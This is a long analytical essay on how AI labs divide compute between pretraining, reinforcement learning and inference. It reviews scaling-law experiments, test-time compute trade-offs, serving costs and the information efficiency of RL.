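### Whether OpenAI kept using GPT-4o's base model

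Equal loss suggests equal pretraining, but the comparison would be much cleaner if the models shared a base model. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. By their account, OpenAI's improvements over 18 months came from post-training and RL alone.

SemiAnalysis offers no evidence for this in its article. The claim has since become widely accepted, and gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls it "basically common knowledge" that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. But gw's link leads back to the SemiAnalysis article, so it adds no independent support.

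The best support came ten months after the article, when OpenAI published identical losses for GPT-4o and o1, which is what we would expect if the two models shared a base. A commenter in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about Anthropic, taking Kaplan's chart as confirmation that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5 came from the same pretraining run.

The evidence is weaker for later models. An unchanged base model tested on the same code should give the same loss every time, so o3's very slightly lower loss suggests that OpenAI altered the base model a little or used a closely related one. For the GPT-5 series, the main evidence is GPT-5.2's similar loss, but a new, cheaper base model could also have reached that loss.

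Kourabi and Patel also write that OpenAI gathers data from its various projects and feeds it back into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which a model continues to learn from selected data. This does not quite fit their claim that post-training and RL produced all the gains, because models that began from the same base could have had quite different training before RL started. o1 very likely shares GPT-4o's base, and o3 likely does or comes close. It is plausible but unproven that the GPT-5 series shares it too.

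Their account would only partly support the allocation explanation even if it were entirely right. They write that OpenAI has since "fixed their pretraining problems", which implies that OpenAI kept the old base model at least partly because attempts to replace it had gone badly. If so, OpenAI turned to RL because it was having trouble with pretraining as well as because RL was a better use of money.

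But the obstacle may have been specific to OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google got significant gains from larger pretraining over the same period. They estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it. That model scored 144.6 on the public index in March 2025, and o3 scored 147.1 a month later, with overlapping margins of error. If the estimate is right, a lab that still relied mostly on pretraining nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model, which is evidence against a limit that applied to every lab.

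The allocation explanation is plausible only if large gains were available without better pretraining, since otherwise moving compute away from it would have made no sense. The paired scores establish this about as firmly as outside evidence can, at least for programming and mathematics and for base models already as good as GPT-4. They are much weaker evidence against the limit explanation, because a lab disappointed by its larger runs would have had even more reason to look for such gains and could have found the same ones.

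## Experiments that split a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 are three combinations of pretraining and RL that OpenAI chose, so their scores don't show what a different split of the same compute would have achieved. Several research groups have studied this by varying the amounts of pretraining and RL in models small enough to train many times.

### The chess experiment

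Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran the most thorough of these tests, using chess in place of ordinary text. With chess, the researchers know exactly what a model has seen in training, and a program can check every answer. Each model went through three stages:

1. In pretraining, it learned to predict the next token in records of human games from the website Lichess. The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters and trained on about 200 million to 52 billion tokens.
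2. In fine-tuning, it studied worked examples for 33,000 chess puzzles. Each example explored several lines of play before settling on an answer.
3. In RL, it made eight attempts at each puzzle and received a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else.

The researchers pretrained models of four sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) and saved copies of each at 8 to 11 points along the way. They gave every copy the same fine-tuning and then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL. At any total budget, they could then compare a copy that stopped pretraining early and had more RL with one that pretrained for longer and had less. They counted 6 FLOP per parameter for each pretraining token and 10 for each RL token, because RL also includes generating the text and checking it against a reference model.

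When the budget was small, nearly all of it was best spent on pretraining, because extra RL could not make up for a weak pretrained model. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

### The joint scaling law

Shen and colleagues summarise the results in one formula, which combines pretraining and RL:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

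R is the reward after RL, meaning the fraction of test puzzles the model solves on a single attempt. L is the pretraining loss on unseen human games, N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the compute spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the reward a model with loss L would reach if C_RL equaled C_ref. The function g gives the reward added by each tenfold increase in RL compute.

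The fitted version of f is:

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

A model with a loss of 0.55 should therefore solve about 14% of the puzzles after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and one with a loss of 0.47 should solve about 34%. The function g rises by about 0.017 for every tenfold increase in pretraining tokens and by about 0.01 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Pretraining thus raises the share of puzzles a model solves after a given amount of RL and makes further RL more productive.

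Predicting the result of an untrained combination also requires its pretraining loss:

L(N, T) = 0.412 + A / N^0.40 + B / T^0.68

Here A and B are fitted constants, and 0.412 is the irreducible loss.

The researchers tested the law by leaving out each of their 36 RL runs in turn and predicting it from the others. The typical error was about 0.02 in reward, or two puzzles in a hundred. When they left out every run of the largest model, the error for those runs rose to nearly 0.05. The law is therefore a good description of the models they trained, but it is less accurate for a model even one size larger.

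### The best split at a small and a large budget

The fitted law gives the best combination of model size, pretraining and RL for each budget. RL's best share of compute was about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model did. By the study's own loss fit, the larger model suits roughly 70 times as much pretraining compute, so RL compute would rise about a hundredfold between the two budgets. A lab following this law would therefore still expand pretraining greatly as its budget grew, even as RL's share increased.

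A simplified example shows why the share rises. Suppose one model's loss would level off at 0.45 with unlimited data and is 0.10 above that level at the small budget. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 0.05 to the reward. These three numbers are invented, but f and the exponent on data are the fitted values.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 8.2 × 10¹⁷ | 8.2 × 10¹⁸ |
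| Pretraining loss | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gain from pretraining, as a rate per tenfold increase | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Gain from RL, as a rate per tenfold increase | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Best RL compute (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Best RL share of the total | 18% | 28% |

The best split is proportional to the two gains, for the same reason that the best ratio of pretraining to RL was a/b in the earlier economic argument. The best share never changed there because a and b were constants. In the chess law, RL's best share rises because the gain from pretraining shrinks as the loss approaches its floor, while RL keeps adding the same amount. RL's share would be higher still if g rose with the number of tokens, as it does in the full law. The share rises only slowly when the lab can also choose the model's size, because a larger model has a lower floor, which keeps pretraining worthwhile for longer.

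The trend is more reliable than any single percentage. The predicted reward is almost flat near the best split, so a range of splits comes within 0.005 of the maximum, and the law's typical error is several times that difference. Shen and colleagues show that the whole range moves towards RL as the budget grows.

The answer also depends on the measure of success. When a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle and needed only one to be right, RL barely helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. On that measure, more pretraining could be a better use of the same compute.

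### Why the law fails at frontier budgets

A frontier lab can't use the law to decide how to divide 10²⁶ FLOP, because at that scale it predicts that models solve more than 100% of the puzzles. This happens because the RL term has no upper limit. The pretraining term doesn't cause it, since f is only about 0.68 even at the lowest possible loss of 0.412.

If g is 0.05 for a 50-million-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens, the fitted coefficients would raise it to about 0.14 for a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. An RL run of 10²⁵ FLOP is five tenfold steps above the reference amount, so the predicted reward is 0.68 + 5 × 0.14, or about 1.4. This is impossible because the reward is the share of puzzles solved, which cannot exceed 1.

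RL progress follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then faster, then flat. Most of the chess runs ended before the plateau, so the researchers fitted a straight line to the part they could see, with compute on a logarithmic scale. They warn that the line is not evidence of unlimited improvement. When the line's prediction fails, the recommended split is wrong too. Because the line never flattens while pretraining reaches its floor, following the law would eventually mean spending almost the whole budget on RL, even though in practice the return on RL would also be falling.

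In a theoretical study, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) found that RL's best share of compute first rose with the budget and then fell. They replaced the language model with a network simple enough to analyse mathematically. Pretraining received the largest share at every budget they examined. Unlike the chess study, theirs also let the amount of fine-tuning vary, and fine-tuning took over some of the compute at larger budgets. The two results could therefore both be right, but RL's best share does not always rise with the budget.

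### Whether RL adds ability or draws it out

If RL only makes a model more consistent at things it could already do, its gains must end once the model is consistent. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave models many attempts at each problem to test whether RL is limited in this way. Its measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

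In an invented example, a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any one attempt. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its chance of solving each problem within 128 attempts (pass@128) is 92%. After RL, the model solves the first problem 60% of the time and never solves the second, so its pass@1 rises to 30% and its pass@128 falls to 50%. RL has made the model much more useful but narrowed the set of problems it can solve.

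Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models across mathematics, coding and questions about images. The models with RL were ahead when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about 9% at 128 attempts. To check whether the base model had just guessed correctly, the researchers read its working on the hardest problems it had solved in one benchmark. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt had valid reasoning.

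This is good evidence about RL on open models in early 2025, and the paper limits its conclusion to "current" methods. It is weaker evidence about whether RL was worth the compute, because a user normally sees one answer, and a lab that relied on the base model would have to generate 128 attempts and then find the right one among them.

Later experiments suggest that the result depends on which problems researchers use. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied the difficulty of arithmetic word problems by changing the number of operations. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems of 2 to 10 operations and then applied RL at different levels of difficulty. On problems like those used in pretraining, RL improved pass@1 but left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues had found. But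 RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, slightly too hard for the base model, raised pass@128 by up to 42%, and the improvement extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations. RL on problems far too hard for the base model did not help in the same way, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from.

The two studies are compatible because Yue and colleagues had mostly tested subjects that pretraining already covers well. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* derives a related condition mathematically, finding that RL improves steadily with more data as long as the tasks are not too difficult. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, or planned sequence of training tasks, can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

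RL had both effects on the chess models. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already rated highly. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Greater confidence in moves already rated highly explains only a small part of the change in the model that Shen and colleagues examined. The best single factor for sharpening the model's original probabilities accounted for only about 17% of the change.

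RL still depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues varied how often pretraining included simple problems in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. RL failed to carry the model's skills over to that setting when these problems made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% it succeeded even on the hardest problems. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, ran into the same problem when they used RL to teach chess to language models. All their models stopped improving far below expert level, which the researchers attribute to the pretrained models' poor understanding of chess.

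*Physics of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that a missing skill is hard to add after pretraining unless the later training lasts about as long as pretraining did, which effectively makes it more pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further, concluding that pretraining sets the ceiling on performance. That is too strong if it means that RL cannot produce new abilities, since Zhang and colleagues observed some. It is more plausible if it means that pretraining limits the basic skills that RL can combine into new abilities.

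### Complements or substitutes

Pretraining and RL are complements if more of one raises the return on the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers it. A lab can neglect pretraining indefinitely only if RL can replace it. If the two are complements and a weak base model limits what RL can achieve, the lab eventually has to improve the base model.

The simplest reason to expect pretraining and RL to be complements is that RL learns from success. Patel and colleagues model an attempt as several decisions, all of which must be right to earn a reward. With six decisions, a language model that gets each one right 60% of the time earns a reward on about 5% of attempts, while one that gets each right 90% of the time earns a reward on 53%. Better pretraining therefore gives RL more successes to learn from for the same RL compute.

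In the chess law, pretraining and RL are complementary because g rises with pretraining tokens. If g starts at 0.05, ten times as many tokens raise it to 0.067, so each further tenfold increase in RL adds a third more reward than before. Part of this effect could be an illusion, because progress along an S-shaped curve is slow at the start and a weak model might take longer to reach the steep part. Its low slope would then be temporary.

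The plateau is a better test, but Shen and colleagues could estimate it only for their 20-million-parameter model, because the RL runs for other sizes didn't go far enough. Across ten amounts of pretraining, the estimated plateau ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved, and copies of the model with lower pretraining loss generally had higher plateaus. If these estimates are right, no amount of RL would let the weakest copy match the strongest. This is the most direct evidence that a weak base model limits what RL can achieve, although it comes from one very small model and the plateaus are partly extrapolated.

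Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from mid-training. At equal compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Giving RL 20% of the compute produced the best single-attempt results on moderately hard problems, while giving it 80% worked better on the hardest ones. A lab can therefore strengthen a base model without starting from scratch. It can also distill from a stronger model, which Yue and colleagues found does add new reasoning patterns. Both methods could delay a return to large pretraining runs, but distillation requires that someone has already built a stronger model.

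Although pretraining and RL complement each other, a lab can still trade one for the other in the short run. A lab with a good base model and very little RL can gain more from RL than from a better base, as o3's lead over GPT-4.5 illustrates. Further RL on the same base should then bring smaller gains as the model approaches its ceiling. On this reading, OpenAI could keep its main models near GPT-4's pretraining loss through 2025 and still improve them quickly, but not indefinitely.

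That fits the allocation explanation, but it also fits a lab that wanted a better base model and failed to train one. The experiments do weaken one argument that pretraining has reached a limit. *EvoLM* (2025), an earlier study of several training stages, found that the gains from post-training level off as pretraining and RL compute grow. Shen and colleagues point out that ordinary diminishing returns in pretraining loss would produce this result, so it need not mean that more pretraining is useless or harmful.

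### From chess to frontier labs

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics as in chess. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, saved it at 14 points, and gave each copy the same fine-tuning and RL. Copies with more pretraining reached higher scores and improved faster under RL. The link between pretraining loss and RL results is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to chess. The experiment doesn't establish the best split between pretraining and RL for language models, because it varied only the amount of pretraining and kept the model's size the same.

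The best split is probably different for language models. Chess needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and almost no knowledge of the world, and every puzzle has one correct solution. Training on ten times as many tokens also removed about 79% of the chess models' loss from limited data, compared with about 48% for language on the usual estimate. The gains from pretraining on chess therefore shrink sooner, which probably makes RL's best share rise faster than it would for language. Frontier models also have to handle many subjects, whereas the chess models' RL training and tests used the same kind of puzzle.

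Shen and colleagues divided a budget of FLOP, but a lab has a budget of chip time. When gains depend on the logarithm of compute, the best share of chip time for RL stays the same however many FLOP a chip performs per hour in each stage. If that share is 28%, RL would receive only about 10% of the FLOP at the chip speeds assumed earlier, because it uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

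Under the chess law, making the total budget about 75 times larger raises RL's best share by only eight percentage points. At the leading labs, post-training typically used about 1% as much compute as pretraining until 2024, but xAI reported roughly equal amounts for Grok 4 in July 2025. The largest training runs grew far less than 75-fold in that time. Returns to pretraining diminish much too slowly to explain so large a shift, even allowing for the differences between chess and language. Better RL methods explain it more easily, which moderately favours the allocation explanation.

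This argument doesn't cover a sudden limit, such as a shortage of good text. The chess experiments had 54 billion tokens of games available and used at most 52 billion for any one model, so no model had to repeat data. If a frontier lab had used up its best data, its returns from further pretraining could have fallen much more steeply than in any of these experiments.

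## How much of the gain came from longer thinking at answer time

Reasoning models had more RL than their predecessors and also wrote much longer answers. If the longer answers produced most of the improvement, a lab that favoured RL over pretraining was partly replacing compute used once in training with compute used on every query. The extra compute per query would also give the lab a reason to keep its base models small, whatever returns it expected from pretraining.

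### OpenAI's two charts

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US math olympiad. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, and the other against the compute used for each answer. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic scale, and the points rise in a roughly straight line, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points.

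By Ord's reading, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 17 points per tenfold increase. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, so outsiders can't tell how much compute either increase involved. The charts also don't fully separate the two effects, because a model can learn to write longer chains of thought during RL. Some of the rise in the RL chart may therefore come from longer thinking.

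Results in OpenAI's appendix suggest that extra test-time compute helped little before reasoning training. Using 64 times the compute to generate 64 answers and take the most common one raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 9% to 13%, while it raised o1-preview's from 45% to 57%. However, voting among short answers is different from writing one long answer.

### Ord's decomposition

In October 2025, Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing a reasoning model with its predecessor at equal token counts. He used Epoch AI's benchmark results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch had run with several limits on thinking, and for Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. The method has three steps:

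1. Plot Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and draw a line through them.
2. Read off the score on that line at the number of tokens Claude 3.6 Sonnet wrote. The gap between this score and Claude 3.6 Sonnet's actual score is the gain from training at a fixed length.
3. Attribute the rest of the improvement, which lies further along the line, to longer chains of thought.

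On MATH level 5, a set of hard high-school competition problems, the gain with reasoning length held fixed was 6 percentage points. Reasoning chains about 30 times as long added another 28 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

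Epoch AI had used the same data for its roughly even split. It estimated the effect of training by comparing Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off, but the newer model still wrote two to three times as many tokens. On Ord's line for MATH, each doubling of length adds almost 6 points. Counting the gain from one doubling as part of training's effect would raise training's contribution from 6 points to about 12 and lower the share from longer chains to about 66%. Epoch also measured the gains in equivalent pretraining compute rather than percentage points, so the two splits would differ somewhat even with identical assumptions.

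Ord's figures come from one pair of models at one company. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had other improvements, RL's own contribution was even smaller. A straight line can't continue forever because scores stop at 100%, but Ord found that most of the gain still came from longer chains when he fitted a curve instead.

It is harder to say which change caused the gain. Judging by GPT-4o's results with 64 answers, Claude 3.6 Sonnet would probably not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much. As Ord says, the longer chains helped because RL had taught the model to use them, so the 28 points required both RL and longer chains. His split is most useful for working out costs, since it identifies the part of the gain that a lab pays for again with every answer. It doesn't show how much capability the lab would have had without RL.

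### Whether later progress needed ever more thinking

The move from ordinary to reasoning models could have been a one-time increase in answer length. Progress would be much harder to sustain if each new generation also cost more to run for the same work.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) found moderate evidence that these costs are rising exponentially. Ord used METR's chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending per task, and divided the cost by the horizon to get a rate per hour of human work. At their most economical points, the models cost between $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and $40 for o3. Near the limit of its abilities, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly rates. But the sample was small, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those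 of o1. Ord thought this might have made the newer models look several times too expensive.

In February 2026, Greenblatt argued in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a model should use more tokens on larger tasks. An engineer charges about eight times as much for an eight-hour job as for a one-hour job, but that doesn't mean engineers have become less efficient. Greenblatt considered inference scaling worrying when the model's cost rises as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same work, and suspected that this explained little of the progress in 2025. The post's charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it.

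Ord replied that the cost curves for OpenAI's reasoning models cross in METR's data, so more RL did not always make a model cheaper for tasks of a given length. Greenblatt answered that METR had produced those curves by cutting agents off early, and that an agent designed for a small budget might have done much better on that budget. Ord agreed that the curves do not show the best performance available at each cost.

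A later analysis on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the distinction with METR's task-level data. For each model, it selected completed tasks near the model's time horizon, estimated the model's cost from the number of tokens, and divided that by the cost of paying a person to do the same work. The typical ratio was about 3%, with no upward trend across models. The analysis then counted a task as solved only if the model stayed below a spending cap. The time horizon doubled about every three months with no cap, and about as fast with a cap of 1/32 of the human cost.

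According to the analysis, Ord's hourly rates were so high because his method divides the budget needed to reach a horizon by the length of that horizon. The horizon also depends on success at much longer and more expensive tasks, which raises the budget and inflates the rate. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method, reaching a horizon in that range takes a budget of more than $10 per task.

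Redwood's estimate of 3% is probably too low for typical work, because it covers only successful attempts, which tend to be cheaper. Including failures raised costs, particularly for o1 and o3, but there was still no upward trend. Redwood has the better evidence on the trend. Its result is also compatible with Ord's decomposition, since answers could have become about 30 times longer when reasoning models arrived, with their cost then remaining a stable fraction of human cost.

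When the cost stays at a fixed fraction of the hourly rate, longer tasks still cost more. At 3% of $120 an hour, a one-hour task costs $3.60 and an eight-hour task costs about $29. As models take on longer work, a lab needs more chips to serve each request, even if customers are getting good value.

However, the cost of any fixed task falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that the gains from RL come largely with longer reasoning chains, but disputes that the added cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is still about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses a large set of benchmark prices, puts the usual decline at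 five- to tenfold a year. Epoch warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the small distilled models behind some of these savings.

### Trading training compute for thinking

A lab can reach a given level of performance with a large model that answers briefly or a smaller one that thinks for longer. Snell, Lee and colleagues compared these options in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), a month before OpenAI announced o1. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 extra compute to revise its answers or search among possible solutions, and tested it against a model about 14 times as large that gave a single answer. They used competition mathematics problems, which they sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the smaller model solved them.

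To make the comparison fair, they counted both training and use. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and the same training data, the smaller one can use this many times its normal inference compute before its total reaches the larger model's:

k = M + 3(M − 1) / R

Here R is the number of tokens the model generates over its life divided by the number it was pretrained on. The 3 appears because training uses three times as much compute per token as generation. With M equal to 14, the three values of R they tested give:

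| Tokens generated per pretraining token (R) | Extra inference the smaller model can afford (k) |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | about 258 times |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 | about 16 times |

On easy and medium problems, the smaller model with more thinking often did better than the larger one, especially when R was low. The larger model usually did better on the hardest problems or when R was high. A lightly used model spreads its training compute over few answers, so it makes sense to train a smaller model and let it think longer. With heavy use, long answers take up most of the compute. Snell and colleagues left out the compute needed to judge each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem, so a real system would have saved less compute.

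Later work found larger effects in favourable conditions. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on a mathematics benchmark when the smaller model had a well-chosen search method and a second model to score its steps. The best method depended heavily on the models and the problem's difficulty. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, likewise found no single best strategy across eight open models.

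*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the most recent estimate for reasoning models. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14. Either way, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took more than ten times as many tokens. The comparison mixes models of different ages and makers, so better training methods could account for part of the gap.

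A cleaner comparison in the same study uses two open models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a hard scientific programming benchmark, it gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, an easier test, the smaller model gained more. Longer thinking is therefore a weaker substitute for training when the problems are hard, as Snell and colleagues had found.

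### When a larger base model pays for itself

Suppose a lab can train a small model for $20 million or a large one for $200 million. The large model has three times as many active parameters, so generating a million tokens costs $6 instead of $2. On hard queries, the small model needs 10,000 tokens to do what the large one does in 2,000. On easy queries, both need 500.

A hard query then costs 2 cents on the small model and 1.2 cents on the large one. An easy query costs 0.1 cents on the small model and 0.3 cents on the large one. The large model recovers its extra training cost after this many queries:

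extra training cost / saving per query

If all queries are hard, that is $180 million divided by 0.8 cents, or 22.5 billion queries.

| Share of queries that are hard | Average cost, small model | Average cost, large model | Queries to recover $180 million | Time at 500 million queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 cents | 1.20 cents | 22.5 billion | 45 days |
| 40% | 0.86 cents | 0.66 cents | 90 billion | 180 days |
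| 20% | 0.48 cents | 0.48 cents | never | never |
| 0% | 0.10 cents | 0.30 cents | never | never |

The small model is cheaper to serve whenever more than 80% of requests are easy, no matter how heavily it is used. Even when 40% of queries are hard, the large model takes six months to pay off, and by then a competitor may have made it obsolete. A lab serving a general chatbot could therefore reasonably choose the small model even if its researchers expected the large one to be better. That choice would not mean that the lab was neglecting pretraining or that larger runs had stopped improving models.

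In this example, the large model is cheaper per query only if the small model needs more than three times as many tokens. Ruiloba Portilla's fourteenfold difference on hard science questions would far exceed that threshold, if a tenfold difference in training compute corresponds to roughly three times as many parameters. Serving costs thus favour small base models for routine requests and larger ones for difficult work, and the balance should shift towards larger models as customers give them harder tasks.

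### Small models and small pretraining runs

A small model can still have a large pretraining run if the lab trains it on more data. The 2022 Chinchilla study recommends about 20 tokens per parameter as the most efficient ratio when only training compute is considered. Training a smaller model on more tokens than that, called overtraining, takes extra compute up front but saves money on every answer. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models shrank by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla recommendation.

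In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed a training budget and a separate inference budget, then looked for the model size, amount of data and number of attempts that gave the best chance of at least one correct answer. In one comparison with equal budgets, a model with 37 million parameters got 50% on a word-prediction test, while the best Chinchilla-style model, with 455 million, got 27%. The inference budget allowed about 27 attempts for the small model and about two for the larger one. By the study's formula for compute, the small model was trained on around 3,100 tokens per parameter.

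The advantage survived fine-tuning, but none of the models had more than a billion parameters or were trained with RL. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. The study is decent evidence that the expected use of a model should affect the design of its pretraining run. It doesn't imply that the run should use less compute, since both models had the same training budget.

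Serving costs can lead a lab to keep its models small, but they limit pretraining compute only if something also stops the lab from adding data. A shortage of good text could do that. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 167 trillion tokens to use 10²⁶ FLOP, more than five times the 30 trillion that Meta reported for Llama 4 Behemoth. With 30 trillion tokens, the run would use 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4. A lab that keeps its models small to reduce serving costs and can't get much more good text could therefore have little use for a much larger pretraining budget.

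Distillation weakens the argument, because a lab could train a very large model and serve only a small one distilled from it. Serving costs therefore explain the size of the models labs released well, but the size of their largest pretraining runs less well.

### What inference costs the labs

The incentive to save on serving was very large by 2026. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), Anthropic projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter. Futurum puts Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, at roughly 50%. The data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated about 44% from compute data. At those margins, direct costs would be $5.5 billion to $6.1 billion for the quarter, about twice what Anthropic spent on inference compute in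 all of 2025.

At a frontier lab, most of that is probably the cost of running models. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that about 81% of OpenAI's equivalent costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. If Anthropic's direct costs had been 10% higher, they would have eliminated roughly all of its projected profit. A 10% saving would have paid for three training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the prices estimated earlier.

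Customers were also pressing for lower prices. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, many of which were disappointed by the savings from AI, and quotes Sam Altman calling concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

These figures show how strong the incentive had become, but they come from a year when labs were already returning to larger pretraining runs. They are weak evidence about OpenAI's reasons in 2024 and 2025, when its inference bill was much smaller. A large inference bill can also justify more pretraining, if the better base model makes answers short enough. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord suggests that a lab might split its compute into perhaps three parts pretraining, one part RL and two parts inference. He expects labs to go back to pretraining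 for some of their gains as the cost of longer thinking limits what they can serve and what customers can afford.

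## How quickly the gains from reinforcement learning shrink

If a lab moved compute to RL because the gains required little of it, the lab has a reason to return to pretraining once further gains require a lot, even if nothing about pretraining has changed. In October 2025 Ord argued that RL was close to this point, based on how little information RL gives a model and on the slopes of the few RL curves that OpenAI had published.

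### How much a model can learn from one attempt

Ord sets out the information argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model predicts each token and can learn from the difference between its prediction and the correct token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes at most about 16 bits. A model that already predicts well has less to learn from each token, and Ord estimates this at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

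In RL with right-or-wrong scoring, the model gets one score at the end of the whole attempt. The information in that score is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the model's chance of success. H is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 50%. It falls to 0.47 bits when p is 10% and to 0.08 bits when p is 1%, because the model almost always fails, so another failure provides little information.

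An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and pretraining provides 30,000 times as much. RL also takes more compute per token, about 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6, because the model has to generate the text before training on it. That raises the ratio to 40,000 when comparing bits per FLOP. If an agent writes a million tokens before it gets a score, the ratio rises to 4 million.

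The figure of 3 bits may be too high. GPT-4's published loss of 0.91 on OpenAI's code equals 1.3 bits per token, and some of that is noise no model could predict. But even 1.3 bits is 13,000 times as much as RL provides per token in the shorter attempt.

The implications of this ratio are much less clear. Ord points out that some bits are more valuable than others. Much of pretraining goes into predicting things like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas the score in RL measures the skill the lab wants. Graders can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. RL evidently worked, since o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o despite having almost the same pretraining loss.

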